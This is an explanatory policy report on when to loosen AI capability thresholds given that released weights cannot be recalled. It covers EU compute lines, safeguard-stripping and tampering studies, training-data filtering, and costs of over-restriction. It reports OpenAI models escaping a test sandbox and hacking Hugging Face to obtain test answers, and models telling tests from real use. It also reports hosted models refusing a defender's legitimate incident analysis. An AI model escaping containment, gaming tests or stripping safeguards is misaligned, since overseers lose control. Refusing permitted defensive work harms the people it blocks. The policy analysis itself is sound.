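# Loosening AI capability thresholds when the spread of a model cannot be undone

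## What is a capability threshold, and what are the two ways of getting it wrong?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability, or a proxy for it, above which a model faces extra safeguards, duties or limits on release. Legislators put thresholds in laws and AI companies put them in their own safety policies for much the same reason. Heavy precautions cost money and slow useful work, so it makes sense to reserve them for models that might do serious harm. But a model that was among the most capable when a threshold was set may be ordinary two years later, and those bound by the threshold then ask for it to be loosened. The hard question is how readily to agree, given that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

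### Three forms of threshold

The best-known legal threshold is in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. The article sets apart a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a model is presumed to have the capabilities of that class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total measures how much computation went into training the model.

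*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends estimating the training compute of the usual kind of language model as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU line of 10^25. A single Nvidia H100 chip, at a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need more than 300 years to reach that line. The 16,384 chips that Meta used would take about eighteen days at 40% of peak speed, which is a normal rate. The European Commission estimated in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that training a model at the line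 costs tens of millions of euros.

A model that crosses the line can still go on the market, but its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several parts of it, but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

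Compute is only a proxy for capability, but it is convenient because developers can estimate it before the model exists. Companies' safety frameworks usually specify the worrying capability directly. A mid-2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls this a "tripwire capability" and pairs it with an if-then commitment. If a model has the capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. The primer's example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Under its Preparedness Framework, as it stood in 2024, OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories. It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only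 those at "high" or below.

A threshold can also be a decision about who may use or download a model. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers and customers send requests to it, so the provider can monitor use, filter answers, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. In 2023 Meta chose a position in between, giving the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who asked for them, but a week later the weights had leaked online (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). Regulators can now decide on access too. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*,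 2026).

How people access a model affects how well its safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training. Bernardi and colleagues add that even a small team can do it cheaply. So a capability that is tolerable in a model on a monitored server may not be tolerable if people can download the model.

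### What counts as loosening

Raising a compute line loosens the rule, because fewer models exceed it. If the Commission moved the EU line from 10^25 to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer fall under the presumption, even though the model itself had not changed. Lowering the line, or demanding more of the models above it, tightens the rule.

A rule can loosen even if its capability threshold doesn't change. In the Carnegie example, a developer may deploy a model that has the tripwire capability only where "a determined actor would reliably fail" to extract weapons advice. Changing "reliably" to "usually" would make the commitment much weaker without changing the tripwire. Moving a model from hosted access to open weights has a similar effect, because the provider gives up its ability to monitor use and withdraw the model.

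The way compute is counted can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, far over the EU line. But if only the largest component counts, the figure is exactly 10^25 and the EU presumption doesn't apply, because it requires more than 10^25. Erben and colleagues favour counting only the largest component because it is practical, but they concede that a developer could use the method to hide compute.

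A compute threshold can also loosen without anyone changing it. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Bernardi and colleagues note, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number required. To the extent that such savings come from better algorithms, however, a given capability needs fewer operations each year and eventually falls below a fixed threshold, which then no longer restricts it.

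### Why anyone would loosen a threshold

One reason is that society may have adapted. Societal adaptation means the defences, habits and institutions that reduce the harm a given capability can do. Bernardi and colleagues limit it to measures that lower the damage without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They divide the path to harm into use, initial harm and wider impact, and look for a measure that takes effect before each. For example, a criminal might use a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to obtain, which hinders the use. It can train employees and flag suspicious messages, which makes the break-in less likely to succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft is worth less. The European Commission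 has accepted the general point, writing that the set of systemic-risk models may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models".

But society does not adapt automatically as years pass. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to the fall in road deaths among British pedestrians, which was partly due to speed limits and safety campaigns that people had to introduce. Anyone who claims that society has adapted to a capability should be able to name the equivalent measures.

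Another reason is that a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite a count of 56 models, trained by 29 organisations, that used more compute than GPT-3. A threshold fixed at one level of capability would in time apply to small firms and perhaps private individuals, and Bernardi and colleagues consider policing on that scale impractical and undesirable. For a threshold set in compute, however, Erben and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the number, so that it keeps catching the same capability, while societal adaptation and a regulator's limited capacity to assess models may be reasons to raise it. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover large numbers of old models.

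Better measurement can also justify loosening a threshold. Most of the tests that the Carnegie Endowment describes use tasks easier than the one that matters, since nobody can run the ideal experiment of asking novices to build and release a weapon. A model that fails the easier task probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by applying safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. A more exact test lets them shrink the buffer and apply safeguards at a higher level of capability without accepting more risk.

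Finally, some thresholds were right for the models of their day but have become outdated. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues argued in 2025 that the 10^25 threshold would cover earlier generations of models that likely pose no systemic risk, and proposed raising it to 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to this change by April 2026.

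These reasons don't carry equal weight, because only some of them bear on danger. Adaptation means that a capability does less harm than it used to, and better measurement may show that a model was less capable than people feared. Cheaper capability and overstretched assessors make a restriction harder to run but don't reduce the harm. EU law blurs this difference. Under Article 51, the Commission amends the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", and the capabilities at issue are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model can fall out of the class because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it can still do everything it could before. The Carnegie tripwire is absolute, because it depends on what a model could help somebody do, whatever else is on the market.

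### The two errors

Whoever revises a threshold decides whether to loosen it, but cannot fully observe whether the capability is still dangerous.

| | Capability can still do serious harm | Capability has become safe enough to release |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold loosened** | Error: loosening too early | Correct: people gain the benefits |
| **Threshold held** | Correct: the restriction prevents harm | Error: holding too long |

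Loosening too early means lifting a restriction while the capability can still do serious harm. Holding too long means keeping it after the capability has become safe enough to release. Both are errors of timing, because adaptation can move a capability from the left column to the right over a few years. The form of release also matters, since the same model can belong in the right column as a hosted service but in the left as open weights. The table therefore applies to one capability, one kind of access and one date at a time, and a single verdict on a whole model will usually be too coarse.

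### The asymmetry argument

If the two errors were equally bad, the sensible policy would be to estimate which column is likelier and act on that. The case for caution denies that they are equally bad. Put as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. Spread is permanent. Loosening puts a capability in the hands of people who would not otherwise have had it, and nobody can take it back. The Commission can lower a compute line by the same legal instrument that raises it, a delegated act, but no delegated act deletes a file from a stranger's hard drive.
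2. Over-restriction is recoverable. If the line proves too strict, the authority can lift it at the next review, and the benefits arrive late instead of never.
3. Evidence improves with time. Testers develop better tests, incidents involving weaker or hosted models show where harm arises, and defenders build protections that others can check. Whoever decides later decides with more knowledge.
4. Therefore the burden of proof falls on loosening. Where there is real doubt whether a capability is still dangerous, the line should stay where it is.

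The asymmetry argument justifies waiting even when a capability is probably safe, provided the harm in the unlikely case would be grave enough and the drawbacks of waiting small enough. It still allows loosening once the evidence meets the burden of proof. Waiting for better information has a formal counterpart in economics called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The buffer in the Carnegie primer already builds caution into the decision to impose safeguards, because developers apply them before the capability has clearly arrived. Under the asymmetry argument, developers and regulators should be similarly cautious when deciding whether to remove them.

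This applies most strongly to open weights. A provider that widens hosted access and regrets it can narrow it again, although users will keep what they learned in the meantime.

Critics who appeal to substitutes, meaning other models or routes that give an actor the same capability, dispute premise 1. They can accept that spread is permanent and still deny that this particular threshold decides whether it happens, because another developer will release something equivalent anyway. Others dispute premise 2, that over-restriction is recoverable. Some argue that certain lost benefits never come back, however promptly the authority later lifts the restriction, and some that a rule covering too many harmless models loses credibility that a later correction does not restore. The worry about premise 3 is that evidence and defences come largely from use, in which case the authority learns little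 by keeping the restriction in place. A critic can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion, arguing that a small chance of permanent harm can matter less than a large and certain loss, even a temporary one.

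## What cannot be undone once weights or techniques have spread?

The asymmetry argument assumes that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This is very nearly true of published weights but only partly true of a hosted model. Permanent access also doesn't always mean permanent harm, since people can repair some kinds of damage.

### After the upload

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights, usually to a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes what happens next. Some people who download the files upload them again under their own names. Others shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware, retrain it for a particular job or build it into a product. The developer's page may soon be one of several sources, and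 the developer has no list of the others.

A provider that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the old one. The developer also has no logs to search for misuse and no accounts to close, because the model runs on other people's machines.

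Recall is the hardest of all because it has to reach every copy to succeed. Platforms can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Suppose that 500 people download a model before its developer withdraws it, and that each has an independent 1% chance of keeping a copy and sharing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Deleting a model therefore does more to prevent misuse by many casual users than to prevent an attack that needs only one determined group.

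### Two releases that Microsoft withdrew

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the developers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Microsoft had lost control of the model before it finished that test. By the time it deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers. It kept the model available and published its own findings in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

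Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice, a model that generates up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. The project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), records that the company released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger version. A mirror site, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, still offers that version from a copy uploaded on 4 September, along with a community-maintained replacement for the deleted code. The 17.6 gigabytes of files fit on an ordinary memory stick. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and modify the material, and the mirror's operators say this permission still applies. If they are right, Microsoft gave up any legal means of recalling the model when it released it, as well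 as the technical means.

Neither case involved a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the reports don't trace serious harm to the surviving copies. But both cases show how little time a developer has to withdraw a model before it spreads. WizardLM-2 was available for only a few hours, which was long enough for people to copy it. The evidence that prompted VibeVoice's withdrawal came from people using the released model, and by then others could already have copied it.

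### A hosted model that came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a hosted model. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce.

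The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending the model a test message about every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. In under five hours, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

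The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Everyone who used Fable 5 from July onwards got the new safeguard, even if they preferred the old version. Anthropic could also restore access selectively. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5 returned to the public.

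Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension was too restrictive, and the government corrected the error in less than three weeks.

During the suspension, users could get nothing more from Fable 5, but they kept whatever code and advice they had obtained in the more than three days it had been available. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it would not have affected copies already on other people's machines.

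### How long built-in safeguards last

A developer that publishes weights has to rely on protections inside the model, chiefly its training to refuse dangerous requests. People can undo that training quickly. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. Its report, republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), also describes tests with Alice, an AI safety group, in which altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and the number of people who downloaded the models may be far lower. Google replied that the problem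 is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

Broader testing supports Google's description. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and was able to tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The team's paper, *TamperBench* (2026), used nine kinds of attack under a common procedure, because earlier studies' attacks and measures had differed too much to compare their results.

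The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing a model's refusals can measurably degrade its performance, so a model that no longer refuses may still give poor answers. Removing refusals also adds no knowledge, so the danger of an altered model depends on what it had already learned. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start may therefore offer another form of protection.

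### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In one version, they discarded every document that the search flagged, 8% to 10% of the total. In another, they ran the flagged documents from part of the data through a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

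O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their general abilities did not appear to decline. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back. Attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

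This was a large improvement, but when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could still use it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with information. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

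*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026), casts doubt on the improvement itself. They ask whether removing information can guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore a capability. They define recovery time as the number of training updates needed to bring the model's error on a task below a chosen level, so a guarantee would set a minimum number of updates. They measure the remaining information as mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero if the released model reveals nothing about the removed material.

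Rosati and colleagues prove that measuring the information a model contains about a capability can't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. Two models can give identical answers and contain the same information, yet relearn at very different speeds, because the internal arrangement of the weights affects how far each update moves the model. A guarantee based only on information would have to hold for the faster of the two. In one example they construct, the information is exactly zero and the capability returns after a single update. Filtering may still slow an attacker, but a developer can't infer a delay from the absence of the information.

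Rosati and colleagues also retrained the *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 updates, repeating each run three times. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the material used for retraining, while the filtered model reached 58.5%. After an adjustment that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance to tampering. Filtering did somewhat better on questions held back from the retraining, where the adjustment raised the filtered model from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, and three runs are too few to show whether the remaining gap is real. The experiment was also much shorter than the 10,000-step test of 2025, so it doesn't show how the two models would compare under a longer attack.

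O'Brien (2026) has since written on the forum LessWrong that he is somewhat worried his paper was too optimistic. He now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and wants companies to invest in stronger methods.

Some developers are already relying on filtering. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. Even if they are accurate, the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor at hacking. Moonshot had deliberately kept the model's general coding skills,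 many of which are also useful for finding and exploiting flaws.

### Why a released model can become more dangerous

People get better at using a model's weights after they are published. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers refine a model for particular tasks, or let it use more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone who has the weights can apply such techniques to an old model, including techniques invented after its release.

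Tools can have a similar effect. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't answer questions from memory but could answer them when given the right passage, so a search tool might supply what the training data left out. Software that lets a model carry out many steps in sequence can turn isolated answers into a finished piece of work. Better prompting can also reveal abilities that testers missed. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes it more likely that a dangerous capability will go unnoticed before release.

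A judgement about danger can go out of date quickly, as O'Brien's did. In 2025 he and his colleagues played down the risk from models with search tools, reasoning that an attacker could use the search tool without the model. By autumn 2026 he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he could write the code himself. He attributes the mistake to giving too much weight to the chatbots of 2025. His agents run on newer models, so his experience doesn't show that any particular old model has gained as much. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights in 2025 could easily have made the same forecast, and could not have withdrawn the weights once it proved wrong.

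Developers can anticipate part of this problem by testing how harmful their own models can be made before releasing them. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before publishing them in August 2025, and reported that even these versions didn't reach its "high" capability thresholds. This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, but it depends on the methods available at the time, so it sets a lower bound on what the model may eventually do.

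The danger can also fall, because defenders benefit from many of the same techniques and society may adapt to the capability faster than attackers improve their use of it. Whether the danger rises or falls, the developer of an open-weight model can no longer respond. A hosted provider can retest a model with newer methods and strengthen its safeguards at each review, so it needs to be confident only that the model is safe until the next one. A developer who publishes weights needs that confidence for as long as the model might be useful to an attacker.

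### How capabilities spread without the weights

The techniques that make a model capable can spread even if the model stays on a server. Researchers publish methods and release code, and readers can't unlearn the methods. VibeVoice's technical report remained available after Microsoft withdrew the code, and volunteers maintained their own version of the software. Platforms may also decide against removing a technique. GitHub hosts the software that the Financial Times used to strip Llama's safeguards. It told the newspaper that it prohibits content directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

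A published method is even harder to recall than weights but, unlike weights, it does not give the recipient a working model. Someone who reads a paper about training may still need data, skilled staff and a great deal of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing a technique therefore tends to spread a capability first to other well-funded developers, though a technique for altering an existing model can spread much faster.

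Distillation is cheaper than developing a leading model from scratch. A developer sends many prompts to a capable model, records its answers and trains another model to imitate them. The Combating Terrorism Center says distillation can preserve much of a large model's performance in a smaller one that runs on modest hardware. It adds that a small specialised model routinely beats a large general one in a narrow field. Someone who wants one dangerous capability might therefore not need to copy the whole model.

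The provider of a hosted model has some defences against an imitator who trains another model on its answers. It can look for suspicious patterns of requests, limit how many prompts a customer sends and close accounts. Safeguards that block dangerous answers also keep those answers out of the imitator's training data. Withdrawing the hosted model stops further collection, but the provider can't retrieve the answers already recorded or the model trained on them.

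Theft would remove the difference between hosted and open models. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, and wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. Most of the most capable models are closed, which makes closed models the most attractive targets. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some of the necessary improvements, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. The leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 is a related case, though Meta had given those weights to researchers.

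Hosted access is therefore partly reversible. If a regulator loosens a threshold for hosted use and later reverses the decision, the provider can stop new requests within hours, as Anthropic did. But the longer the model has been available, the more answers people will have collected and the more chances thieves will have had to steal the weights. This is a reason to review hosted access early, while withdrawing it would still achieve most of its purpose.

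### Permanent access and permanent harm

Even if access to a capability is permanent, the damage it does may be repairable. This depends on the kind of attack. Bengio and colleagues list measures that can reduce the harm at different stages:

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the attack** | Stronger log-in checks; finding and fixing weaknesses | Screening orders for dangerous DNA; checking customers' identities |
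| **During the attack** | Isolating infected systems while backups keep essential services running | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine |
| **Afterwards** | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Using stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment |

They caution that there is little evidence about how well such measures work against attacks that use AI. But the contrast between the two columns doesn't depend on AI. After a cyberattack, a software company can issue a patch that fixes the vulnerability on every machine that installs it. The attacker still has the model but can no longer use it to exploit that vulnerability on those machines. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, reportedly helped foil attempts to exploit one in 2025. In well-maintained software, each repair leaves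 fewer vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit with a released model.

A contagious pathogen can keep spreading without further effort by the attacker, and nobody can issue a patch that removes it from infected people. Quarantine may contain an outbreak and vaccines may end one, but it takes time to identify the disease and to make and distribute a vaccine, and people may die in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If a mistaken release contributed to an epidemic, access to the model and much of the harm would be permanent.

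There are exceptions on both sides. Restoring a computer from a backup doesn't make stolen medical records private again, and an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people. Many organisations are also slow to install patches, or depend on old software that nobody maintains. A biological agent that doesn't pass between people can severely harm those exposed without starting an epidemic.

Defenders have an advantage against biological attacks because someone who gets dangerous advice from a model must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, whereas a cyberattack may require little more than a computer. Governments can tighten DNA screening and customer checks after a model's release, which may prevent an attack even though they can't withdraw the model. How much this helps depends on whether an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't apply the checks consistently.

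These physical checks reduce the chance of a biological attack, but they don't make an epidemic easier to reverse once it has begun. The case for caution is therefore stronger for biological capabilities than for most cyber capabilities. If tests suggested that one model was as close to being dangerous at designing pathogens as another was at finding ordinary software flaws, a regulator could reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety before allowing the pathogen model's weights to be published.

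## What does a threshold kept too low cost, and can the cost be recovered?

The second premise of the asymmetry argument is that over-restriction is recoverable, since the authority can lift the restriction later. An authority can nearly always lift a restriction, but whether anyone can make up for what people lost while it lasted depends on the kind of benefit they lost.

Some benefits come only once, such as the proof of a theorem. If a restriction keeps a mathematician from using a model for a year, her proof may arrive a year late but is otherwise the same. Other benefits recur, and the ones missed during a restriction are lost. If a model would help hospitals prevent 50 data breaches a year, restricting it for a year means 50 extra breaches, and lifting the restriction prevents only later ones.

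### Three groups of cost

The costs of delayed revenue and paperwork are mostly recoverable. A developer that must wait six months before selling a model can usually sell it afterwards. The hours staff spend on compliance reports don't come back, but money can compensate for them, and the expense ends when the rule is lifted. Society may lose less than the developer, because customers who can't buy one model often buy another.

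Lost market position, skills and research communities are only partly recoverable. Businesses that build their products around a rival's model during the restriction have reasons to stay with it. Researchers who can't get capable models to study may change subject or move abroad, and they won't train students in the field they have left. Once the restriction ends, developers can try to win back customers and universities can rebuild research groups, but this may take years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in the US, considers restrictions a greater risk to innovation and liberty at present than open models are to security, but it doesn't estimate how large the losses would be.

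Deaths and breaches that earlier access to a model would have prevented cannot be undone. A restriction can also leave a lasting weakness in technology, as US export rules did by encouraging weak encryption that stayed in use long after the rules changed. Such losses may be a small part of the total in money, but they matter most to the asymmetry argument because they are as permanent as the spread of a model. Anyone who claims such a loss has to show that someone was ready to use the model in time, that the model could have prevented the harm, and that no other available tool could have done so.

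### Hosted models that refused to help a defender

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their models, discovered an intruder in its production systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later established that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with their refusals reduced, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

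Before anyone knew this, Hugging Face's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. They wanted to use AI models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading commercial models on the providers' servers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were among these models and refused much of the work. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the safeguards couldn't tell whether the team was defending or attacking. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that he also said the hosted models were slower and more expensive.

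The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that analysing the log with AI took hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials and the attack data also stayed inside the company.

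The case shows that a safeguard can obstruct legitimate defenders during an emergency. The attacker's models ran with reduced refusals, while the safeguards on the commercial models applied in full to Hugging Face. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders. The usual measures of a restriction's cost, such as lost sales, can miss this kind of harm. Anthropic lost little revenue when its models refused the log, but the refusal delayed the responders when time was short.

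It is much less clear that the refusals caused permanent harm. Hugging Face hasn't published how much time it lost, or linked any stolen data to the delay. Jernite said that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack "very quickly", which suggests that an earlier start might have limited the damage. But ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the team used the model mostly to investigate afterwards. It cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had read the later technical reports closely and found no evidence that open models provided significant defence in real time. On the present evidence, any harm from the refusals was recoverable, although the same refusals might cause permanent harm during a faster or more destructive attack.

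The case is also weak evidence on whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, because the obstacle was a filter on hosted models, which a provider can change without publishing anything. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted security teams use its models for defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards. According to Republic World's *AI vs AI*, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf responded to this kind of proposal by saying that defenders need access "within hours or even minutes". That is a good objection to applying after an attack, but a company could apply beforehand. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an incident, though it recommends one that they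 can run themselves.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to find an alternative, since it had the hardware and staff to run a large open model, both of which a small hospital might have lacked. But the company's business depends on open models, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (2026). In that article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called proprietary models dangerous to rely on during an attack. The company was more restrained in its original disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

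*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) generalises the defenders' complaint in a mathematical model. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, imitate a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, while many defenders can't. In the model's baseline, these attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for an adequate alternative and defenders wait 1.43 years, so a restriction leaves defenders without the capability for about four and a half months longer than these attackers. Commey chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism rather than measuring them. Even if they were accurate, the restriction might still be worthwhile, because it also keeps the capability from opportunistic attackers who would never have found an alternative.

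### The two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar pair of errors for decades, and they have much better data. They can approve a drug that doesn't work or does more harm than good, or they can reject or delay one that works. If a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay means 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, and approving it later can't undo those deaths.

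Approving a bad drug is also a more visible error than delaying a good one. Doctors can often identify the patients a bad drug injured, and journalists can interview them. When a good drug arrives late, the patients who died waiting look like ordinary victims of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment could have existed. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

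In a conventional drug trial, statisticians set the pass mark so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If they make the test stricter without enrolling more patients, fewer ineffective drugs pass but more of the effective ones fail. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use 2.5% for every disease.

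Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, starts with a probability that the drug is ineffective and puts a cost on each error. Leaving aside the costs to patients during the trial, the quantity to minimise is roughly:

expected cost = P(ineffective) × α × C₁ + P(effective) × β × C₂

Here α is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, and C₁ is the harm its side effects would then do. β is the chance of rejecting a drug that works, and C₂ is the suffering and death it would have prevented. Isakov and his colleagues estimated the relative sizes of C₁ and C₂ from data on the US burden of disease in 2010. They then calculated the α that minimized the expected harm for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

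| | Chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| **Conventional standard, all diseases** | 2.5% |
| **Best value for pancreatic cancer** | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| **Best value for prostate cancer** | 1.2% to 1.5% |

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, so rejecting an effective drug would do great harm. The best standard, as calculated, is about ten times as permissive as the conventional 2.5%. Prostate cancer is usually less deadly, so a patient has less to gain from an uncertain drug, and the best standard is roughly twice as strict as the conventional one.

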